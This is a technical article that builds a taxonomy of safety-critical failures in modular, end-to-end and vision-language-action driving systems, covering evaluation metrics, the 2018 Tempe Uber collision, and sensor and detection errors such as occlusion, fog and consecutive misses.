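# Safety-critical failure modes in autonomous driving: a taxonomy across modular, end-to-end and vision-language-action architectures

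## The three architectures and what counts as a failure

An automated driving system turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers build such systems in three main ways. A modular system splits the task into separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes a defined output to the next. An end-to-end system is a single neural network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also turns sensor data into a path, but it takes in text as well as images and can write out reasoning before it plans.

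*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces the end-to-end approach back to ALVINN, a 1989 network that used 29 hidden units to map a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser scan to a steering direction. Modular systems nevertheless became the standard in industry. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the vehicles of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless cars, as the model for the first wave of modular systems. VLAs arrived only in the last few years, after language models had become good at describing images.

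The three architectures differ in where a dangerous mistake can begin and in what traces it leaves for an engineer to find. These differences show up in an ordinary scene where a car drives at 50 km/h along a street of parked vehicles and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

### One pedestrian, three systems

In the modular system, cameras record images, a lidar (a laser scanner) measures distances as a cloud of 3D points, and radar measures range and speed. Perception software turns these data into a list of objects. At first the list contains only a stationary van. Once enough of the pedestrian is visible, the software should add a second entry with a class label, a 3D box and a velocity. Prediction software uses the list to compute where each object may be over the next few seconds. The planner uses those forecasts to compute a trajectory, a series of positions with times attached,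 which in this scene should end in a stop. A controller converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

Each handover is a message that an engineer can log and read. If the car hits the pedestrian, the engineer can replay the drive and look for the first wrong message, such as a list without the second entry or a forecast that the pedestrian would stay at the kerb. But a message carries only the kinds of information its designers included. A detector typically passes on a box and a label, as Kapse points out, and drops the rest of the scene. A human driver who notices a pair of feet under the van has a reason to slow down, but the object list may have no field for that information.

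The end-to-end network need not contain any such list. Its layers turn images into arrays of numbers and then into a trajectory, and no array has to correspond to "pedestrian". An engineer can inspect the arrays, but they have no labels, which is why *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes poor interpretability among the main weaknesses of these networks.

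Some end-to-end networks produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD, which Jiang and colleagues describe, computes maps of lanes, occupied space and movement, and these extra tasks give the network more to learn from than the driven path alone. After a collision, an engineer may find the pedestrian marked on the occupancy map. That would rule out the explanation that the network missed the pedestrian, but it would not show what the trajectory depended on.

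A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. Hu and colleagues write the system as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (images, text, the car's own motion), F is the vision-language model, and H is the action head, which turns the model's internal state into a driving output, a. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the source of many of the detailed results on driving VLAs, arranges the data in a sequence of images, the car's recent motion, reasoning, and trajectory. The model predicts the reasoning and then the trajectory, each from everything before it in the sequence.

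In the pedestrian scene, the text might read "slowing for a person coming out from behind a van." The action head then computes an acceleration a and a curvature for each of 64 time steps of 0.1 seconds. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these values into positions. It updates the speed v by the rule v(next) = v + 0.1·a, so the planned speed cannot drop from 50 km/h to zero between two points. A conventional controller follows the resulting path.

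With a VLA, the engineer has images, a few sentences and a trajectory, and can compare the sentences with the trajectory. This is more information than a plain end-to-end network provides, but less than a log of messages between modules, because a modular planner gets information about a pedestrian only through those messages, whereas the VLA's action head can use the images as well as the text. Experiments are needed to determine how far the text controls the trajectory.

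Developers train end-to-end networks and VLAs in two ways, often one after the other. Imitation learning adjusts a network until its output resembles what human drivers did in recorded drives. It teaches little about situations that are rare in the recordings, or about how to recover from mistakes the human drivers did not make. Reinforcement learning lets the network act (usually in simulation), scores the outcome with a reward function and makes high-scoring actions more likely. The network can then learn from its own mistakes, but only from those the reward function penalises.

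Recordings contain many parked vans but very few pedestrians stepping out suddenly from behind them, so imitation alone gives the network little practice at this scene. Reinforcement learning can provide more practice if the reward covers the right behaviour. *Alpamayo-R1* uses imitation first and then GRPO, an algorithm that samples several outputs for the same scene and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward has three parts: a grade from 0 to 5 that a second AI model gives the reasoning, a rule-based check that the text and the trajectory describe the same manoeuvre, and a penalty for distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

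### The Alpamayo models and their names

NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Alpamayo models, so outside researchers can run them and look for failures, but it keeps the training data private. NVIDIA has renamed the models often enough to cause mistakes. The 2025 paper calls its model Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA (2026) launched it as Alpamayo 1 on 5 January 2026, and by August it had become Alpamayo 1 Nano, according to NVIDIA's reference page *LLM Info* (2026). Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March and is now called 1.5 Nano. The largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA released its weights on 4 August.

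NVIDIA treats Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1 as the same model, but it helps to distinguish them when reading results. The released Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion parameters, while the reinforcement learning experiments in the Alpamayo-R1 paper used a version with 0.5 billion. A failure rate from the paper therefore may not hold for the released weights.

The input also limits what the model can take into account. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 by default receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds. The software also shrinks each image to about one eleventh of its original pixel count. If the pedestrian walked behind the van a full second before stepping out, a human driver might remember it, but none of the frames that reach the model would show it.

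A production car would also not run these published models. NVIDIA describes them as teacher models for the data centre, which developers distil into smaller student models by training a compact network to reproduce the large one's outputs. The 2025 paper does report road tests, with 99 milliseconds from input to output, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres. More recent work targets smaller computers. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) appeared in November, and in December NVIDIA presented Alpamayo 2 Edge for industrial vehicles and mobile robots. A student can lose abilities that its teacher had, so tests of the open weights are more informative about driving VLAs in general than about any particular car.

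### What developers say they run

Many systems mix the three designs. Hu and colleagues use the term "dual-system" for VLAs in which a slow vision-language model supplies advice or an intended manoeuvre and a separate, faster planner computes the path. UniAD mixes the designs differently, as a single network with module-like outputs inside it. Alpamayo 2 Super can pass a short statement of intent, such as "yield" or "change lanes", to a conventional planner.

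Company statements from 2026 about VLAs on the road mostly describe plans. Einride (2026), a Swedish maker of self-driving trucks, said in October that it would adapt Alpamayo to its vehicles and run it inside a safety architecture that keeps full authority over the truck, which would make the system a hybrid. The model will first run in "shadow mode", where it produces outputs without controlling anything. Live road evaluation is planned for the second half of 2027, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*. Mercedes-Benz also intends to use Alpamayo but has given no date for production cars, according to Finance.ua's *Mercedes та Nvidia створять ШІ для безпілотних авто*. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, and it warns against treating its 600,000 downloads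 as deployments.

In its early 2024 release notes for Full Self-Driving version 12, Tesla announced that a single end-to-end network had replaced hand-written code for driving on city streets. In December 2025, Waymo described a hybrid system in which the parts exchange learned features but the system also keeps readable representations of objects and road elements for checking. These are the clearest descriptions of the two companies' designs, but either design may have changed since, and outsiders cannot check the descriptions against the software in the cars.

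### Fault, failure and hazard

When a car does not brake for a pedestrian, safety engineers use separate terms for the stages of what went wrong. In everyday speech, people use most of these terms interchangeably. The definitions of fault, error, failure and hazard below paraphrase ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The other three terms come from failure analysis.

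| Term | Meaning | In the pedestrian scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An abnormal condition that can make a part fail | A cracked lens blurs one side of the camera image |
| Error | A gap between a computed value and the correct one | The object list contains the van and no pedestrian |
| Failure | A part or system does not do what it should | The perception software does not report the pedestrian |
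| Failure mode | The recurring form a failure takes | Missed detection of a partly hidden person |
| Cause | Whatever brings the failure about | The blurred image |
| Effect | What the failure leads to further along | The planner holds 50 km/h |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The car approaches a person at speed without braking |

Whether an event counts as a failure or a cause depends on the component under discussion, so a perception failure is a cause when the planner is being analysed. Different failure modes can also lead to the same hazard. A planner that received a perfect object list but held its speed would put the pedestrian in the same danger, and a better detector would not help. A hazard does not always lead to harm. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way in time, nobody is hurt, but the failure is the same.

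ISO 26262 ties failure to a fault, such as a cracked camera lens. This definition fits neural networks badly, because a detector can miss a pedestrian even when the camera works and the software runs as written. This can happen if its training data contained few people who were half hidden by a vehicle. ISO 21448, a companion standard on the safety of the intended function, calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of specification or performance that can cause danger although every part works as built. The weakness can remain in the system for years without consequence until a triggering condition, a circumstance of the scene, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In this example, the triggering condition is a person emerging from behind a van. Most of the interesting failures of learned driving systems are of this kind, so "failure" has to cover them as well as broken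 parts.

Whether a developer must handle a triggering condition depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate. SAE J3016 lists weather, geography, time of day and road features among those conditions. If the ODD is "city streets by day, up to 50 km/h", parked vans fall inside it and the developer must handle them. A developer who knows about the weak detector can also narrow the ODD, for example by lowering the speed limit to 30 km/h. Firm braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in about 16 metres from 50 km/h, but in about 6 metres from 30 km/h. The lower limit gives the detector more time to find the pedestrian, though it doesn't improve the detector itself.

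A failure is safety-critical when, without other intervention, it can lead to injury or death in a situation the vehicle can plausibly meet. Failing to detect a pedestrian is harmless if the pedestrian is walking away on the far pavement. Braking for a plastic bag is a nuisance on an empty road but can be safety-critical with a lorry close behind. A false sentence in a VLA model's reasoning is harder to classify because it does no immediate harm if the trajectory is right, but it becomes safety-critical once a monitoring system or an engineer relies on it to decide whether the car is driving safely.

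### How a good score can hide a collision

Researchers test driving systems either open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop evaluation, the system plans a trajectory from recorded sensor data, and researchers compare the plan with what the human driver did. The plan doesn't affect the recording, so if the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, the next frame still shows the view from the human driver's car, which did brake. In closed-loop evaluation, the system's actions move the car, usually in a simulator, and change what the system sees next, so a late reaction can lead to a collision.

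The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and the recorded position:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖planned position at step t − recorded position at step t‖

The sum runs over all T steps. Collision rate is the share of test scenarios in which the car hits something, and researchers can compute it in either kind of test.

In the pedestrian scene, a plan that hits the pedestrian can score much better on ADE than one that stops in time. Suppose the recorded driver brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h and stops one metre short of the pedestrian. One plan copies this driver but starts braking a tenth of a second later. It would need another 1.4 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 8 km/h. Its ADE over 6.4 seconds is roughly 1.1 metres. A second plan brakes harder, at 8 m/s², and stops five metres short of the pedestrian. Its ADE is about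 3.2 metres, almost three times that of the first plan.

Average displacement error (ADE) measures how closely a trajectory matches one human driver's. It weighs errors in every direction equally and doesn't account for where pedestrians are. The common variant minADE is more lenient. *Alpamayo-R1* has the model produce six trajectories and scores only the one closest to the recording, so the other five could run through a pedestrian without affecting the score, even though the car might follow one of them.

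The same paper contains a real example. Its researchers trained versions of the model with different rewards and counted each version's close encounters with other road users. The version with rewards for reasoning and for consistency had an ADE of 1.92 metres and a close-encounter rate of 6.2%. Adding a reward for safety worsened ADE slightly, to 1.94 metres, but reduced the close-encounter rate by about 40%, to 3.7%. Anyone who chose between these two versions by ADE would have picked the more dangerous one.

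Scores also depend heavily on the test set. NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 lists a minADE of 1.11 metres on 937 difficult samples, while its reference page lists 0.916 metres, apparently on a larger set. The two pages differ more on closed-loop driving, listing 0.81 and 1.37 for a score based on kilometres between bad events. The model could therefore look much better or much worse than a rival depending on which page a reader used.

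NVIDIA itself wrote, when it launched the models, that open-loop evaluation no longer suffices for systems of this kind. Closed-loop results deserve a careful reading too. The paper tested its model in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives as 3D scenes, on 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. Compared with a version that produced no reasoning, the share of scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The close-encounter rate fell from 4% to 3%, with margins of three and two percentage points, and in a set of 75 that is a difference of about one scenario. (NVIDIA's reference page credits the model with a 35% reduction in close encounters. In the paper's own table that figure belongs to leaving the road.)

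AlpaSim, as the paper used it, is closed-loop only for the simulated car, which responds to the scene while other vehicles and pedestrians follow their recorded paths. The pedestrian behind the van would step out at the same moment and walk at the same pace whatever the car did. The researchers also excluded every event in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the reconstructed images become unreliable there. A wide swerve around the pedestrian could therefore end in a crash that no metric counts.

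## Ways of sorting failures, and the pipeline layer as the main one

When a car hits something, in a simulator or on the road, engineers have to classify the failure. Suppose a car drives through a stop sign without slowing down. The perception software may have missed the sign, or it may have reported the sign to a planner that ignored it. Snow may have covered the sign, the training data may have contained too few signs of that design, or somebody may have put stickers on it. Several of these descriptions can be true at once, because the first two locate the failure in the software and the other three are possible causes.

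### Four questions about one failure

Sorting failures by pipeline layer shows engineers where to make repairs. A pipeline layer is a stage of the driving task (sensing, perception, prediction, planning, control and, in VLAs, reasoning), not a layer of a neural network. If perception misses a stop sign, a stricter rule in the planner won't help, because the planner never receives a sign to apply it to. Developers who count software bugs by module are also sorting by pipeline layer.

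The cause of a failure determines which repairs might work. The cause can be natural, like snow or glare; learned, meaning it comes from the training data or objective; or deliberate, when someone attacks the system. A developer might deal with snow by adding a map of sign positions or narrowing the ODD. More training images may be enough for a rare sign design, but they would do little against an attacker who can print new stickers after seeing the defence.

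Behaviour is what a bystander could see, such as the car failing to stop, stopping late or swerving. Testers can apply this axis without inspecting the software, and hazard analysts have guidewords for it, such as "omitted" and "too late". But all the possible causes of the missed stop sign above produce the same behaviour, so this axis gives little guidance on what to repair.

Severity determines which failures are repaired first. ISO 26262 grades it by the injuries a hazard could cause, from none to fatal. The outcome of a single drive is a poor measure of severity because it depends mostly on luck.

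The pipeline layer works best as the main axis because any self-driving car has to complete every stage from sensing to control, whether or not its software has a separate part for each. The same label can therefore apply to a modular system and to a VLA, so their failures can be compared. Cause makes a good second label because one layer can fail for several reasons. However, the layer is often the hardest of the four axes to establish.

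### Published schemes and how well they sort

A taxonomy of failures is useful if its classes don't overlap, if they cover the cases that occur, and if people can assign a case to a class from the evidence they have. When classes overlap, two engineers may file the same failure in different places, which makes counts unreliable. Failures that fit no class end up in the nearest one. An investigator who has only dashcam video can't tell whether a failure belongs in a class such as "the network relied on the wrong cue".

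*Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) is a survey organised by architecture. Its abstract links modular systems with errors that propagate between modules, end-to-end systems with a lack of transparency, and VLAs with reasoning about rare scenes and with guardrails that keep the reasoning in line with driving rules. These headings suit safety research, and developers can usually say which architecture they have built. As failure classes, they would overlap, because all three kinds of system can miss a pedestrian and a hybrid such as UniAD would fit under two headings. A lack of transparency makes driving failures harder to find but isn't itself a driving failure. Sorting by architecture also assumes an answer to whether the dominant failure changes with the architecture. *Risk assessment in autonomous driving* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2025) also sorts research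 rather than failures, under headings for risk sources, assessment methods, data and system architectures.

*DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) classifies the failures of language-based driving assistants, which are programs that answer a driver's questions. Its taxonomy has four levels. Risk domains (technical, business, societal or ethical) divide into categories, categories into failure modes, and failure modes into "atomic" risks, of which there are 129 in total. Each atomic risk belongs to exactly one combination of domain, category and failure mode, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the risks are mutually exclusive.

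The conclusion doesn't follow, because the condition gives each label a single place in the tree, but one answer can still fit several labels. For example, if an assistant invents a rule about overtaking on the right and states it with complete confidence, the answer fits "Unsupported Claims with No Citation", "Unsafe Advice Violates Law" and "False Certainty in Edge Cases", which belong to three different branches.

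To check that their risks were realistic, Kumar and colleagues gave unsafe prompts to six language models and counted a refusal or a safer alternative as correct. Refusal rates on societal risks ranged from 0% for GPT-4o-Mini to 86% for Claude 3 Haiku. All the rates in that group are multiples of one seventh, so it may have contained as few as seven prompts. Two reviewers labelled the responses and, after discussing their disagreements, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This figure measures agreement on whether a model had refused, but using the taxonomy depends on agreement about which of the 129 risks a bad answer belongs to. The taxonomy also covers only the assistant's answers, not a car's trajectory.

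Corner-case levels describe the scene instead of the system. Breitenstein and colleagues, who proposed them for camera perception in 2020, distinguished five levels, roughly in order of how hard each is to detect:

- pixel, such as an overexposed patch of the image
- domain, such as snow for a network that trained on summer images
- object, such as an unknown animal on the road
- scene, where familiar objects appear in an unusual place or number
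- scenario, where the danger shows only over a sequence of images

An engineer can often assign a level from video alone. But a corner case is only a possible triggering condition, and a good detector may handle it. The scheme also has no class for a poor detector missing an ordinary pedestrian in good light. A scene can also fit more than one level, for example when snow covers an unfamiliar object.

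Human experts wrote these schemes in advance. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) instead uses language models to derive the classes from records of failures. The program starts at the moment of failure and works outwards through the video, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. A vision-language model explains the failure from these frames. A second model is then instructed to sort all the explanations into coherent groups that overlap little and leave nothing out. It repeats the grouping with differently worded prompts, merges the results into one list of classes, and assigns each record to a class or marks it as an outlier.

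Gupta and colleagues could compare the classes with an expert taxonomy only for kitchen robots, for which experts had already defined eight failure modes. The merged list covered all eight. Their method assigned records to classes with an F1 score of 86%, compared with 32% for a simpler method based on text similarity. F1 penalises both missed and wrong assignments. The explanations of individual failures were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones, according to a language model used as a judge. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a neat set of classes can therefore be based on wrong explanations.

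For driving, they used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, because they had no public logs of failures by automated cars. The classes include rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at junctions, unsafe lane changes and failures due to poor visibility. Most describe behaviour, but poor visibility is a cause, so a rear-end collision in fog fits two classes. None could identify a pipeline layer, because a dashcam doesn't record a perception module's output.

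Classes of this kind can still be useful. When the researchers gave a monitoring model the discovered driving classes, its F1 score for recognising dangerous situations rose from 54% to 71%. They also used discovered classes to choose 40,000 extra training samples for an indoor robot, which cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% for the same number of samples chosen without the classes.

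### Finding the layer inside a single network

In a modular system, engineers can find the layer by substitution. Write the planned trajectory as

τ = plan(predict(perceive(x)))

where x is the sensor data. The engineer replaces the logged object list with a correct one, o*, and computes plan(predict(o*)). If the new trajectory is safe, the error came from perception. If it is still dangerous, prediction or planning has a failure of its own, and the engineer repeats the procedure with a correct forecast.

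An end-to-end network does the same work in a single function, τ = f(x), so it has no object list for an engineer to replace. Researchers have to use probing and intervention instead.

Probing tests whether the network has encoded some piece of information. A researcher records the internal numbers h that the network produces for thousands of images, some with a pedestrian and some without, and trains a small classifier on them. A typical classifier computes p = σ(w·h + b), where p is the probability that a pedestrian is present, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If this probe recognises pedestrians in new images, the network has encoded the information, but the trajectory may not depend on it. If the probe fails, the network may still encode pedestrians in a form that such a simple classifier can't detect.

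Intervention tests whether the information affects the trajectory. The researcher shifts h in the direction w, which the probe associates with pedestrians, and recomputes the trajectory. Suppose the car was heading for a pedestrian whom the probe had detected only weakly. If the car brakes in the new trajectory, the signal was probably too faint, which points to perception. If the trajectory stays the same even with a strong signal, the failure more likely lies in prediction or planning. However, the shifted h may be a value that no real image would produce, so the response may reveal little about normal driving. Editing the pedestrian in or out of the camera image avoids this problem, but shows only whether the network as a whole reacts.

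The layer label for an end-to-end network is therefore a hypothesis that needs experimental support. Without experiments, an investigator should record the behaviour and leave the layer unspecified. Text output from a VLA, such as "the road is clear", identifies the layer only if the trajectory depends on that text.

### The Tempe collision

Even a detailed log doesn't always settle how to classify a failure. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own modular driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the system's recorded outputs, timed to a tenth of a second, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

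Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds her label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never became "pedestrian". The prediction software used the label to choose a likely goal. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary.

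Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. It kept detecting Herzberg in new places but had no lasting record of her moving across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary unknown object and planned a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle again and predicted that she would be fully in the car's path. By then, the planned path around her no longer worked.

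A rule for emergencies then delayed the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber worried that the car would react violently to false alarms, so it had the software suppress braking for one second in an emergency and relied on the human operator to act. If a collision was still unavoidable within those limits, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

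This single collision contains at least three failures of the driving system, and they need different labels:

| Axis | Changing classifications | Discarded tracking history | Delayed braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Perception | Prediction | Planning |
| Cause | Learned or designed | Designed | Designed |
| Behaviour | None directly | No early slowing for a person crossing the road | No hard braking in the last 1.2 seconds |
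| Severity in this crash | Low if prediction had not relied on the label | High, because it cost seconds of warning | High, because it kept the impact speed up |

The cause row needs a fourth value, "designed", alongside the usual natural, learned and deliberate causes. It covers choices such as Uber's rules on tracking and braking, which engineers wrote on purpose but not as an attack on the car. The NTSB gives two explanations for the changing labels. In its account of the data, it attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which makes the cause a design choice. In its later analysis, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing there, and it describes identification as a hard task for any such system. That explanation leaves room for a learned weakness in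 the classifier.

The crash is also hard to trace to one layer, because several repairs might each have prevented it. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the software could have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's measured speed. If it had kept her track, it might have done so even with the wrong label, but this is less certain because the software still predicted movement along the lane during the brief periods when a label persisted. After the crash, Uber retained tracking history, allowed for crossings away from crosswalks and phased out the braking suppression. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because the new software combined several changes, this result doesn't show which one was enough.

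A repair to planning alone might also have worked, but only with stronger braking than Uber allowed. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed it to about 28 km/h by that point. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have been travelling at around 50 km/h. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had no such limit, but Uber had switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, the factory system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement.

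The car's behaviour could also mislead an investigator. It slowed from 72 to 63 km/h before impact, mostly for a right turn that the system had already planned at the next junction, but the slowing looks like a weak reaction to Herzberg.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the failures in the log were functional insufficiencies rather than faults in the sense of ISO 26262. The triggering conditions were ordinary and lay inside the ODD. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasional encounters with people crossing mid-block, and its operating limits permitted driving at night.

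The NTSB sorted the crash in another way, naming the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listing Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The pipeline layers don't cover these causes, so an investigator has to record them separately.

### Failure modes by layer and architecture

The Tempe case suggests labeling individual failures rather than whole crashes. The table below sorts the main failure modes by pipeline layer. Adversarial attacks have no row of their own because "deliberate" describes a cause, and an attacker can target any layer. Causal confusion appears under planning because a network can encode the right objects and still base its path on the wrong ones. The last row covers failures that arise when one layer passes its output to the next.

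| Layer | Modular | End-to-end | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Blocked, blinded or misaligned sensors | The same | The same; events outside the few frames that the model receives |
| Perception | Missed objects, wrong classes, false objects | The same errors, often with no object list to reveal them | The same errors; hallucinated objects in the text |
| Prediction | Wrong forecast of another road user's path | Wrong forecast, often only implicit | Wrong forecast, implicit or stated in the text |
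| Planning | Unsafe or needlessly cautious path despite a correct forecast | Causal confusion | Causal confusion |
| Control | Late or inaccurate execution of the path | The same | The same; delay while the model generates text |
| Reasoning | – | – | Hallucinated reasons; reasoning drift |
| Between layers | Errors that spread or grow from module to module | Similar errors, with no messages to inspect | Reasoning-action decoupling |

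## Errors in sensing and detection

In a modular architecture, the planner works from a list of objects, and software called a tracker links each object's entries from frame to frame. The list can be wrong in five ways.

| Error | What is wrong with the list | Typical dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A real object has no entry | The car drives into it without braking |
| False object | An entry matches nothing on the road | Phantom braking: the car brakes hard on a clear road, and the car behind may hit it |
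| Wrong class | The entry has the wrong label | Prediction expects the wrong movement, and the car fails to give way |
| Wrong position or speed | The entry is in the wrong place or has the wrong speed | The car brakes too late or turns across oncoming traffic |
| Lost track | The tracker drops the object or treats it as a new one | The car speeds up towards an object it had already detected, or fails to predict that it will cross |

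Benchmarks obscure these distinctions because scoring software usually pairs each detection with a nearby real object of the same class. If a detector labels a cyclist as a car, the software counts a missed cyclist and a false car, although the planner still receives an object at that location.

Errors in position and speed can make a scene look safer or more dangerous than it is. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) therefore groups overestimated distances with missed objects, because both can keep the car from braking when it should, and underestimated distances with false objects, because both can cause unnecessary braking. It rates failing to brake as the bigger danger for cars following one another on German motorways. At 130 km/h, a false object that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

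A track can be wrong even when each detection is roughly right, as in the Tempe crash, where the system discarded its tracking history. Small position errors can also cause a large speed error. If a detector places an oncoming car one metre too far back and, half a second later, one metre too far forward, the computed speed is off by 14 km/h. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, describes how repeated errors of this kind can lead to a hazardous left turn.

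### Why detectors make these errors

Some errors begin in the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts sensor problems by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's software, and combinations of these. An ageing laser shortens a lidar's range. Radar waves that bounce off reflective surroundings produce "ghost" objects. A software crash can leave the system with the last good camera image, which looks normal but may not show a pedestrian who has since stepped into the street.

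Fog weakens lidar light on the way out and again on the way back. In a simple model that Possenti and colleagues use, the share of the signal that survives is

e^(−2σr), with σ = 3.912 / V

where r is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. With 100 metres of visibility, 14% survives from an object 25 metres away but only 2% from one at 50 metres. Fog therefore tends to hide distant objects first, which takes away braking distance. The droplets also reflect light themselves and add false points to the cloud.

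Occlusion, where one object hides another, can cause detection errors even when the sensors work properly. A pedestrian half hidden by a van returns fewer lidar points and fills fewer camera pixels. *PEM* (2023), a paper on simulating perception errors, reports that larger objects are easier to detect and that lidar works less well on dark surfaces.

Other errors come from gaps in the training data. A rare object, such as a ladder lying in the road, may not resemble anything the detector has learned to label. Bad weather can make the whole image look different from the training data, since even large driving datasets still under-represent such conditions, according to *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026).

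Detectors also give each possible object a confidence score, and the software drops objects that score below a threshold. Ideally, nine out of ten objects with a score of 0.9 would be real. If only six are, the detector is overconfident, and the planner may brake hard for objects that don't exist. Raising the threshold removes some of these false detections but also drops real objects with low scores. A threshold that works well in clear weather may work badly in fog, because the scores were fitted to the training data.

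### A 1% miss rate over ten frames

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car receives ten frames in the second before it must brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is negligible. But suppose the misses have a lasting cause, such as a dark coat against a dark wall. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the first frame, it then misses them in all ten, and the chance is 1%, or one pedestrian in a hundred.

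Real cases lie between these extremes. If q is the probability that another miss follows a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01 · q⁹. This is about 2 in 100,000 when q = 0.5 and about 4 in 1,000 when q = 0.9. The detector misses 1% of frames in all these cases, so a benchmark that scores frames one at a time gives them the same score.

Some evidence suggests that dangerous misses cluster in consecutive frames. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, an older lidar detector, on 25,200 recorded frames, or 1.4 hours of driving. They found three misses that could have led to severe injury if the missed vehicle had been stationary and the car had been driving at the speed limit. These misses lasted 17 frames in total at five frames per second, or just over a second each on average, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 16 metres. The detector was academic, so the number of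 misses is weak evidence of how current robotaxis perform.

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection by keeping an object on its list for a while after the last detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Scattered misses would do no harm in this example. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also reports that, in simulations, the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than how often the system detected the object. Cars with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

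### Detectors in bad weather

Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the detector reports. Lowering the score threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP averages precision over the range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all object classes. A perfect detector has an mAP of 100%.

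In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that merges camera and lidar data into one top-down map. They used nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. They simulated dirty or fogged lenses by blurring parts of the camera images, using the shapes of real dirt patches, and simulated bad weather for the lidar by deleting points at random. They did not retrain the detector for either test. The table shows mean average precision (mAP) in per cent.

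| Sensors used | Clean data | Cameras soiled | 90% of lidar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Fusion helped in both tests, although the combined detector depended much more on lidar than on cameras. The lidar-only detector still reached 56.9% with 60% of its points deleted and got much worse only when more were deleted. In one sequence with 90% deleted, it missed an object that it detected only five samples later (2.5 seconds at the dataset's two samples per second), when the object was closer.

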